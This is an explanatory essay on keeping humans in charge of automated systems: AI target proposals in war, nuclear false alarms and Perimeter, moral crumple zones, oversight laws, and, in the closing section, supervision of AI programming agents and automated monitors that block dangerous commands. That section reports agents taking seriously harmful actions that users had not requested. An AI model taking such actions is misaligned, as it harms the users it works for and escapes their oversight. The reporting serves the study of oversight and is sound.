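AI can also reduce the operator's role long before anyone fires. Language models can go through large amounts of intelligence and help staff find likely targets, and people then approve the strikes. Every attack may formally have a human in the loop, but the number of proposals limits how closely anyone can check each one:

minutes per target = checkers on duty × 60 × hours / targets

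NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran in 2026. One person checking those targets around the clock would have 86 seconds for each. Ten people would have about 14 minutes per target, and allowing half an hour would take 21 people on duty at all times. The checkers may have had longer than this, because planners usually prepare the first day's strikes well in advance. It is not public how many people checked the Iranian targets or how long they spent.

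Early in the same war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records labelled as a military facility. The label was reportedly out of date. The strike drew attention to the military's use of AI, but the public evidence does not establish that AI selected the school. A human analyst using the same record could have made the same mistake, and a checker who consulted only that record would have approved the strike however much time they had. As with the Patriot crews, the checker needs information that the machine did not use. A recent satellite image or a phone call to someone who knew the town would have helped more than another half-hour with the file.

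Directive 3000.09 governs weapon systems, and it isn't clear that a program that proposes targets counts as a weapon system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House committee's version of the defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change". CSIS goes further and proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system. Either change would subject target-proposing software to some of the testing that missiles and drones already undergo.

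### Should human control be a binding rule?

Supporters of a law argue that the present standard is weak. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) objects that nobody has defined "appropriate" judgement and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the new revision, because the military wants weapons that work reliably. But he thought Congress could make a difference by writing the human role in decisions about force into law.

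*AI GUARDRAILS ACT 1 PAGER* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, argues that some military decisions are too consequential for machines, whatever the merits of AI. This objection would still apply if better software reduced accidents. A bill by Senator Adam Schiff, described by Gizmodo, would give a human commander the final say over any action an autonomous weapon takes.

The US government has argued against a ban partly on humanitarian grounds, saying in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less danger to civilians. The Vincennes case shows that this is possible, since Aegis had better information than the crew, but it doesn't show that a machine would be better at telling combatants from civilians in a town. Senator Mike Rounds objects that any AI policy may be out of date within six months, and that it has to take account of what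 adversaries build.

Much of the disagreement is about when a human must make the decision. If the law required approval for every shot, a ship would be almost defenceless against a missile travelling at 900 metres per second, because its crew would have seven seconds to respond. Requiring only that someone order the weapon's use would permit nearly everything. A rule between these two would let a commander approve a kind of target within a limited area and time.

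Such a rule does little unless it sets firm numbers. Just Security gives the example of drones sent to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. A tank moving at 10 metres per second could be 12 kilometres away, so the search area has grown to about 450 square kilometres, and it is unclear whether a tank found at its edge still belongs to the group that the commander approved as a target.

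The evidence from air defence supports different limits for different targets. Over open water, a very fast object flying low towards a warship is nearly always a missile, and waiting for approval can be fatal. When a drone is looking for vehicles or people near a town, the target is usually harder to identify and waiting is less dangerous. The drone can circle or turn back without endangering the people who launched it, so requiring that an operator be able to stop it has much smaller drawbacks. However, the drone would have to give up its attack if its link to the operator were jammed, and an army that is losing ground may not accept that.

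Governments have discussed these questions at the United Nations since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. A formal group of experts took over in 2017, but it works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations that support a pre-emptive ban, which the United States does not support. The United States instead promoted a non-binding political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. The UN had called for a binding treaty on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but in 2025 negotiators were still working on draft text and had not agreed on a definition of the weapons.

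## Nuclear launch: a decision reserved for people

A warship's crew may have to let a computer fire because a late interception is useless. Nuclear retaliation has no such deadline, since no presidential order can stop missiles already on their way, and submarines at sea can still retaliate hours after an attack. Launching within minutes mainly saves the missiles in silos, which an attack might destroy, but it would start a nuclear war if the alarm were false. This imbalance is the best reason for keeping the decision with people, even though a warning may leave them only minutes.

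### From a warning to a launch

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target. Machines already handle some of the steps in the American procedure for responding to one.

| Link | What happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites pick up the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars later track the missile itself | Machines |
| Processing | Computers compare the heat with that of earlier launches and send the results to command posts | Machines |
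| Assessment | Officers confer about whether the threat is real | People, using computer displays |
| Order | The president chooses whether and how to respond | One person |
| Authentication | The president reads out a code from a card, and launch crews compare the coded order with codes kept in a safe | People, using encrypted links |
| Launch | Two officers turn their keys together, and normally a second crew must do the same | People |
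| Flight | The missile steers to its target, and nobody can recall it | Machine |

The two launch officers check that the order is genuine, but they can't check whether the attack that prompted it is real. Their presence therefore protects against a rogue officer, but not against a president who has believed a false warning.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three levels of conference for assessing warnings. Duty officers first held a "missile display conference". If the threat looked possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior commanders. A "missile attack conference" would have added the president, but none had ever been held as of October 1980. In 1979 officers held 1,544 routine missile display conferences and 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. They held two threat assessment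 conferences that year.

The president gets a small part of the 30 minutes, because the assessment comes first and the order must reach the crews before the missiles land. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, put the president's share at three to seven minutes in a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A missile fired from a submarine near the coast may leave the president no time. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when war plans began to include launching while an attack was under way instead of waiting for proof of it.

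Commanders can take reversible steps without asking the president. Bomber crews may start their engines at the first sign of an attack, since a parked bomber has only minutes to escape. The crews can switch the engines off again.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, that the warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that it also raises one false alarm a year. The chance that an alarm is real is then

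p·d / (p·d + f)

where p is the daily chance of attack, d the detection rate and f the number of false alarms per day, here 1/365. The result is about 0.04 per cent, or one in 2,800. The Patriot crews had the same problem, but nuclear attacks are so much rarer that here almost every alarm is false.

| Situation | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| Ordinary day, one sensor | 0.04% |
| The same, but the sensor detects 99.9% of attacks | 0.04% |
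| The same, but with a tenth as many false alarms | 0.4% |
| Ordinary day, two independent sensors agree | 95% |
| Crisis, with a daily chance of attack of 1 in 1,000, one sensor | 27% |
| Severe crisis, with a daily chance of 1 in 100, one sensor | 78% |

The fourth row assumes that the second sensor also gives one false alarm a year and must confirm the first within ten minutes. A year has 52,560 ten-minute periods, so two unrelated false alarms would coincide only about once in 50,000 years. Improving a single sensor can't make false alarms nearly that rare. The American system therefore combines satellites and radars, which detect different physical effects, so the same event is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both.

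The 95 per cent figure holds only if the sensors are independent. If one false alarm in a hundred comes from a computer that handles data from both sensors, the figure drops to about 3 per cent.

A crisis is more dangerous because the same alarm from the same equipment becomes far more believable. Officers would be right to take it more seriously, but with a 27 per cent chance of a real attack, the alarm would still probably be false. If a second sensor that would detect 99 out of 100 real attacks stays silent, that chance falls to about 0.4 per cent.

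### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

An estimate of one false alarm a year turned out to be too low. Between October 1979 and June 1980, four events led to threat assessment conferences at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that runs the warning centre.

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. One of three West Coast radars had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*. Odom wondered how to use the four or five minutes he had left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The radar had in fact detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

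On 9 November, test software simulating a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning display, and the same picture appeared at other command posts. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that it resembled an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles. Ten fighters took off, along with the president's airborne command post, which flew without the president.

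Accounts of the next few minutes differ. Defence Secretary Harold Brown reported to President Carter, in a document forwarded with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), that officers noticed inconsistencies within about a minute and judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Brown added that no American nuclear forces went on higher alert. But Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the National Security Archive reports that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". Brown had the official records, but he also had an interest in reassuring the president, so his timings are open to some doubt.

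A faulty chip caused the alarm of 3 June 1980. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, saw two missiles on its screens, then more, and ordered its crews to start their engines. When its officers telephoned NORAD, the staff there saw no launches, and they had no display of the messages NORAD was sending.

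The officers rejected the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Three days later, NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause, and the bomber crews started their engines again. The chip cost 46 cents, but correcting it, the test procedures and the facilities cost more than 16 million dollars, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

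One well-known story from this period is hard to date. In Gates's version, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, called back to say there were 2,200, and called a third time to cancel the warning one minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter. Gates attributes the false alarm to an exercise tape, which suggests November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date seems likelier, because the faulty chip produced numbers like 2,200 and Odom wrote of listening to a warning conference that night. Gates may have combined the two events.

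Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, but GAO later said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators have the better case about a launch, because nobody had even convened the conference that includes the president. But the officers succeeded on nights when they had good reason to think an attack unlikely, and the political scientist Scott Sagan points out that the same errors could have had worse results if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious confrontation.

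Precautions can also cause alarm on the other side. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the November error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect American bombers preparing to take off and respond in kind, and an official would not rule it out. Hart and Goldwater asked instead whether officers busy tracing a false signal would recognise a real attack that followed.

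### Petrov's decision in 1983

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the satellite system indicated one American missile launch and then four more. He correctly reported a false alarm.

According to Physics Today, Petrov doubted the warning because he expected an American attack to involve a barrage of missiles, not five, and because he distrusted the satellite system. Ground radar had also shown nothing, but this was weak evidence at first because the radars could not have detected the missiles until some minutes later. The small number of missiles was better evidence, because it led Petrov to ask why anyone would start a nuclear war that way, which the computer did not consider.

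Petrov did not control any missiles, though in the popular version he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war by refusing to launch. He was several levels below the people who could order a launch, and the system passed alerts up the chain automatically. His superiors could have waited for radar confirmation whatever he told them. According to the website armscontrol.ru, the launch arrangements of the time remain unclear, and he was under pressure to act. It is therefore impossible to say what would have happened if he had confirmed the attack. He gave his superiors a correct assessment when the machine's was wrong, and that would have mattered most if they had been inclined to believe the warning.

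Investigators later examined Petrov's conduct, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat for equipment the military had rushed into service. An officer who expects to be treated this way has a reason to pass on whatever the computer reports.

### Perimeter and automatic retaliation

Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike could kill them and destroy their communications before they could order a response. Their answer was Perimeter, which the National Security Archive describes as semi-automatic. It worked roughly like this:

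1. The system checked whether certain conditions held, such as nuclear explosions and the loss of contact with political and military leaders.
2. If they did, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets.
3. In flight, these rockets would send launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

The machinery collected the evidence, the duty crew decided whether to launch, and the machinery then distributed the order. How much freedom the crew had is disputed. They may have judged the situation for themselves or had standing orders to launch once the conditions held. Blair was uneasy that a few people had this power "with so much automation". The archive can confirm only that the system may have operated into the early 1990s, though a Russian commander said in 2011 that it was still on duty. Most of the technical evidence remains secret.

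The argument for such a system is that it deters a first strike. An attacker who hopes to escape retaliation by killing the leadership has less reason to try if the response no longer depends on them. In simple terms, an attack is unattractive when

chance of retaliation × damage from retaliation > gain from attacking

and automation raises the first term. Perimeter may also have made a mistaken launch less likely. Leaders who are sure that their forces will respond after their deaths do not have to launch on a doubtful warning, and nuclear explosions on a country's own soil are much harder to mistake than a signal from a satellite.

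But a deterrent works only if the enemy knows about it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Submarines already make retaliation hard to prevent, and a government can authorise surviving commanders, rather than a computer, to use them. An automatic system could also start a war by itself. At the one-in-a-million daily chance used above, an attack would come about once in 2,700 years. Even a system that prevented every attack would have to launch by mistake less often than that to be worth having. Demonstrating this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 8,000 years of operation without a mistaken launch, by the same formula that gives the test mileage for driverless cars.

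Perimeter shows that the technology to send a launch order without the leadership existed by the 1980s. Yet no country is known to have removed the last person from the decision.

### Pledges and laws

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was short and included no means of checking compliance.

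Members of both parties in the US Congress proposed a legal ban on AI launch decisions in 2023. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well, according to the Arms Control Association.

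In late 2025, a UN General Assembly committee backed a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. The United States and Russia voted against it. A separate resolution on autonomous weapons in general, also non-binding, won 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

After President Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His reported remarks did not mention nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch would surely count as a major operation, but requiring a human to be "involved" is weaker than requiring human control. Udinmwen (2026) points out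 in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. An earlier agreement may be more useful during a false alarm. In September the two countries decided to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

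### A human decision based on machine analysis

All these promises concern the final decision, but AI can shape that decision much earlier. In March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces called AI and machine learning "integral" to the command's mission because they help interpret vast amounts of data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes this remark and warns that the speed AI makes possible could weaken human oversight of the main decisions and the plans behind them.

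One program could identify an attack, another estimate its targets and a third recommend a response. A president with five minutes to decide could then approve the recommendation and satisfy the proposed ban, having seen only evidence selected by machines. That consent would be merely formal, like that of the Patriot crews who confirmed attacks on friendly aircraft. The officers of 1979 and 1980 could reject NORAD's warnings because they also received data directly from satellites and radars, bypassing the faulty computer. If the same AI system interprets every source, a second screen will repeat any mistake the system makes.

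## The operator as the person held responsible

A president who approves a computer's recommendation after five minutes may not improve the decision, but still has to answer for it. People are kept in far more ordinary jobs for similar reasons. Someone should be accountable for harm, people often want a human to make serious decisions that affect them, and many laws assume that a machine has a driver, pilot or commander. These reasons apply even if the operator performs no better than the automation. A society might therefore keep an operator who fails the break-even condition, accepting more accidents in exchange for accountability.

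The wish for a human decision is strongest where officials judge individuals. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which people found algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones and found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. A defendant can tell a judge about circumstances that a form doesn't cover, and the judge can make an exception. An autopilot doesn't judge passengers, so few of them would want a human pilot for this reason.

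### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes operators who are held responsible for an accident despite having had only limited control over what the automated system did. Like a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, these operators absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation.

At Three Mile Island, the operators made a serious mistake when they cut back the emergency cooling. But Elish points out that the accident began with clogged filters that had caused trouble for weeks, and that managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. In such reports, "human error" usually means errors by operators, although managers and designers make errors too.

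After the Air France crash of 2009, news reports likewise concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block the speed probes on this model and had begun to replace them, but had not yet done so on the plane that crashed. Certification rules add to the problem because, as Elish describes them, they count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When the handover goes wrong, no certified part has failed, so only the pilot is left to blame.

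Elish chose these accidents to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often operators are blamed this way. Official investigators in both cases also criticised design and training, and France later put Airbus and Air France on trial for manslaughter. Elish's own counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its display indicated that no dose had been delivered, so the technicians could not have known about the overdoses. Months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the press covered the story. Elish infers that operators are most exposed to blame just after a highly publicised accident. In Tempe, the police chief suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault, and prosecutors later charged only the safety driver.

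### Rules that ask too much of overseers

Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict only decisions that software makes alone, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having an employee click "yes". Others require that an official be free to overrule the software. The strictest ones call for "meaningful" oversight, in which the official also understands the algorithm and doesn't rely on it too much.

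According to Green, most research suggests that people can't reliably provide any of this. London police who checked a facial-recognition system's matches judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges tended to make the opposite mistake, overriding software to detain defendants it had recommended for release. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Blame may partly explain the detentions. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the news is likely to report it, while few people notice a needless detention.

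Human oversight can make doubtful software acceptable to a court. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that never changes one is useless.

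Green concludes that these rules give the public false comfort and move blame from the officials who bought the software to the staff who use it. Green would instead require an agency to justify the software in writing and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency could start using the software only after public review and approval.

The evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that oversight works by default, but it does not show that oversight must fail. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors.

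### Testing and designing oversight

An agency can test its overseers with planted errors, as experimenters do to measure automation bias. Suppose the software gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong and the overseer corrects 20 of them. If the overseer also overturns 5 per cent of the 950 correct decisions, this adds about 48 errors, and the total rises from 50 to about 78. If the overseer overturns only 1 per cent, the total falls to about 40. The overseer reduces the total as long as they overturn less than about 2.1 per cent of the correct decisions.

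When an overseer fails such a test, the agency needs to know why. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions that an effective overseer must meet. The right-hand column below applies them to cases from earlier sections.

| Condition | Meaning | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change what the system does | The Qantas A330 captain, whose stick at first had no effect |
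| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the system and the possible interventions | The Three Mile Island crew, who could not see the valve's true position |
| Self-control | The person can direct their own attention and actions | The lone A320 pilots who thought they had nodded off |
| Fitting intentions | The person is willing to do the job | The safety driver in Tempe, who was streaming a television show |

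The paper acknowledges that words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" leave the conditions vague, and the standard depends on the job. But the list makes it harder to blame the wrong party, because an employer or designer controls the first two conditions almost entirely and affects the others through shifts, staffing and workload. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on these conditions and treats oversight as a job that people should find meaningful and be able to master. Researchers could plant errors to test whether people in such jobs also catch more mistakes.

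Accountability can also improve behaviour before anything goes wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, had volunteers do a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. Those who expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation-bias errors. In an earlier experiment, telling professional pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no clear difference, although pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more. Professionals may feel responsible anyway, in which case the threat of blame adds little.

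### Who answers under different laws

| Legal rule | Person named | That person's power | Who answers for the automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation rules | Pilot in command | Final authority over the flight | The pilot, in the first place |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Staff assigned to oversight | Override the output or stop the system | Article 14 doesn't settle this; it sets design duties for the provider |
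| UK act, with someone able to take control | User-in-charge | Takes over on request | An authorised company |
| UK act, with nobody able to take control | None in the vehicle | None | An authorised company, with a licensed operator overseeing the journey |
| German act of 2021 | Technical supervisor | Deactivate the car and approve manoeuvres | Owner, manufacturer and supervisor each have duties |

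The aviation rule is the simplest. The pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the aircraft's operation, so nobody has to work out who decides in an emergency. But Elish notes that the rule has stayed the same for decades while pilots have begun sharing control with computers. An A320 captain has final authority in law but can't override the software's hard limits, and the manuals for the first 737 MAX captains did not explain MCAS.

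Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps to select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system in a safe state. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in policing and border control. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text of the article.

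Article 14 answers part of Green's criticism, because it gives duties to designers as well as overseers. It is weaker on automation bias, since it requires only that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

It also does not apply yet. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. It cites the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design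 changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. In aviation, regulators only have to take the requirements into account when they write their own rules.

Germany's act covers driverless cars in approved areas. The car must work without constant supervision and be able to reach a minimal-risk state (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022, *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*). The technical supervisor must be a natural person, according to the text published by the German justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz). The supervisor can deactivate the car, but the car must be able to counteract a manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger others.

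The post may exist partly because of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which was signed in 1968 and originally required every moving vehicle to have a driver. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists "no driver" and "no remote driving" among the act's starting points, and describes technical supervision as in line with the convention.

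### Moving liability before removing the person

Liability works best as an incentive when it falls on whoever can prevent the harm. In the break-even condition, a driver can influence r and m, but only the manufacturer can reduce L, the rate at which the automation meets situations it can't handle. Suppose a software fault causes two crashes a year, each costing three million pounds, and correcting it would cost one million. A company that pays for the crashes saves five million in the first year by correcting the fault. If drivers pay, the company has no direct financial reason to correct it.

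Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person in the car who is in a position to control it but isn't doing so is a "user-in-charge", and commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. The company that obtained authorisation for the system is responsible instead. The immunity normally ends if the car signals the person to take over and a set transition period runs out. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls or anyone who tampers with the car to make it drive itself outside its operating domain.

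The user must still prove that the automation was in charge and that the transition period had not ended. The evidence will often be in the car's data, so the protection depends on access to it. A company can't go to prison, but the act makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information.

In the next step, a car may travel with nobody able to take control, but only if a licensed operator oversees the journey. Using such a car without this oversight is an offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the car kills someone. Most of this is still to come. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

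Germany also changed liability before it removed the driver. An earlier law on automated cars with a driver kept the owner's liability and doubled its maximum amounts, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. The 2021 act then allowed cars without a driver and required owners to insure the technical supervisor as well, the US Library of Congress reports. In California, by contrast, driverless taxis were on the roads for years before a law that took effect in July 2026 let police send the manufacturer a notice when a car broke traffic rules.

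Taxi companies lose little by accepting liability, because they usually have to pay for their employees' mistakes anyway. If every injury crash cost $100,000, whoever caused it, crashes at Waymo's published rate would cost about 7 cents a mile. A taxi driver who earns $20 an hour and averages 15 miles an hour costs $1.33 a mile.

A carmaker selling to private owners has no driver's wages to save. If its cars had the same crash rate and each covered 12,000 miles a year, it would take on a cost of about 800 dollars per car each year. It would have to recover this from buyers, so it has a reason to sell assisted driving instead and leave the driver responsible. *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026) explains that British regulations taking effect on 7 January 2027 are meant to stop companies from marketing driver assistance as self-driving.

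### How safe the public wants machines to be

In a 2017 survey of about 8,000 people by the bank UBS, 54 per cent said they were unlikely to take a flight without a pilot, and 17 per cent said they probably would. But hardly anyone had seen such an aircraft, so the answers are weak evidence of what people would do if one had flown safely for years at a lower fare.

People also tend to demand more of machines than of other people. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, found that Chinese respondents wanted driverless cars to be four to five times as safe as cars with human drivers. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) traced part of this demand in the United States to people's belief that they drive better than average. The demand can be rational, because a sober, careful driver who switches to a car that is only as safe as the average driver takes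 on more risk.

The UK Department for Transport reports a similar pattern in *Automated vehicles* (2026), its consultation on safety standards. Participants in its six public workshops moderately supported the "careful and competent" driver as a benchmark, and accepted it more readily once they understood that it exceeded the average driver's standard. DG Cities found in a separate survey that a still higher standard could significantly increase public support, although many respondents did not treat safety as a priority. The department nevertheless proposed the careful and competent standard, arguing that a higher one would delay the benefits and that nobody had defined how to measure it.

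Experience can change these attitudes, as it did with lifts, but time alone may not. In annual surveys by the American motoring association AAA, the share of US drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 55 per cent in 2022 to 68 per cent in 2023, and was still 61 per cent in 2025. Most of them had probably never ridden in one. Paid rides in driverless taxis are better evidence that people will use them, but the passengers chose to try the service and don't represent everyone else.

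### Who gains from keeping a responsible person

The accountability argument also serves other interests. Pilots' unions had jobs to protect in the crew-size disputes, and a company may prefer that the driver be blamed rather than its software. The argument may still be right, but it helps to ask what would satisfy the person making it.

Someone who mainly wants accountability could accept a machine without an operator if a named company had to answer for it, preserve the evidence and compensate victims, and if regulators could withdraw permission to operate it. That would not satisfy a union whose members lose their jobs. Paris addressed that concern separately by finding other work for the drivers on line 1 before it removed them.

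A firm's wish for someone to blame is harder to detect, because the firm will also say that the operator is there for safety. Elish allows that a moral crumple zone may arise by accident, so a badly designed role doesn't prove that anyone intended to create one. The four conditions for effective oversight provide a check. If a firm knows that its operator lacks the time, information or power to intervene and still holds that person responsible, the role protects the firm more than the public. The same check applies to a military commander who must exercise "appropriate" judgement over a weapon without knowing how it selects its targets.

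## Human approval of what AI agents do

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. A programmer who supervises one may have to approve hundreds of commands a day and is responsible for all of them. Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people supervise the company's model Claude, found that software engineering made up nearly half of a sample of almost a million actions. People supervise agents in four main ways, which they often combine.

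| Arrangement | What the person does | Operator's place |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Says yes or no before every command | In the loop (consent) |
| Approval of a plan | Accepts, rejects or changes the plan before work starts | In the loop for the plan, on the loop for its steps |
| Interruption | Watches and stops the agent if it goes wrong | On the loop (veto) |
| Review afterwards | Checks the finished work, such as new code, before using it | Out of the loop during the work, in the loop for its release |

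### How supervision changes with experience

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files, unless the user switched these requests off. Anthropic found that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.)

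Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise agents, now by interrupting when they see a problem rather than by approving each action beforehand. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show whether they step in at the right moments. Their most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical details or corrections (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent).

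Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Watching that long for a rare mistake is the kind of task in which Mackworth's observers began to miss signals.

The agent can also stop to ask a question, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. A programming agent can usually wait until its user returns, whereas a car with conditional automation keeps moving while the driver responds to its request to take over.

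### Do people catch dangerous commands?

Research gave reason to doubt the value of having people check AI output before agents were common. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better. These experiments used older models, and most had people make a single decision rather than supervise long work.

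The newer evidence on agents points the same way. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of requests to run a command. This figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with planted errors. It hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated check, a second AI model that can block an action. The published totals imply this breakdown:

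| | Person approved | Person blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 800 | 137 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 110 | 6 | 116 |
| Total | 910 | 143 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the automated check caught 89 per cent. The share that testers blocked fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

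The table also shows that a person would add little as a backup to the check. People stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or 5 per cent, so r in the break-even condition would be about 0.05. They stopped 15 per cent of the commands that the check caught, so people and the check tended to miss the same commands.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers' own projects were not at risk. Someone who knows the code and would have to repair any damage might check the commands more carefully. The published results also don't include how often people blocked harmless commands.

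Data from real use also favour the automated check, but less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The harm was also graded by an AI model.

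Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how an early version of the check worked:

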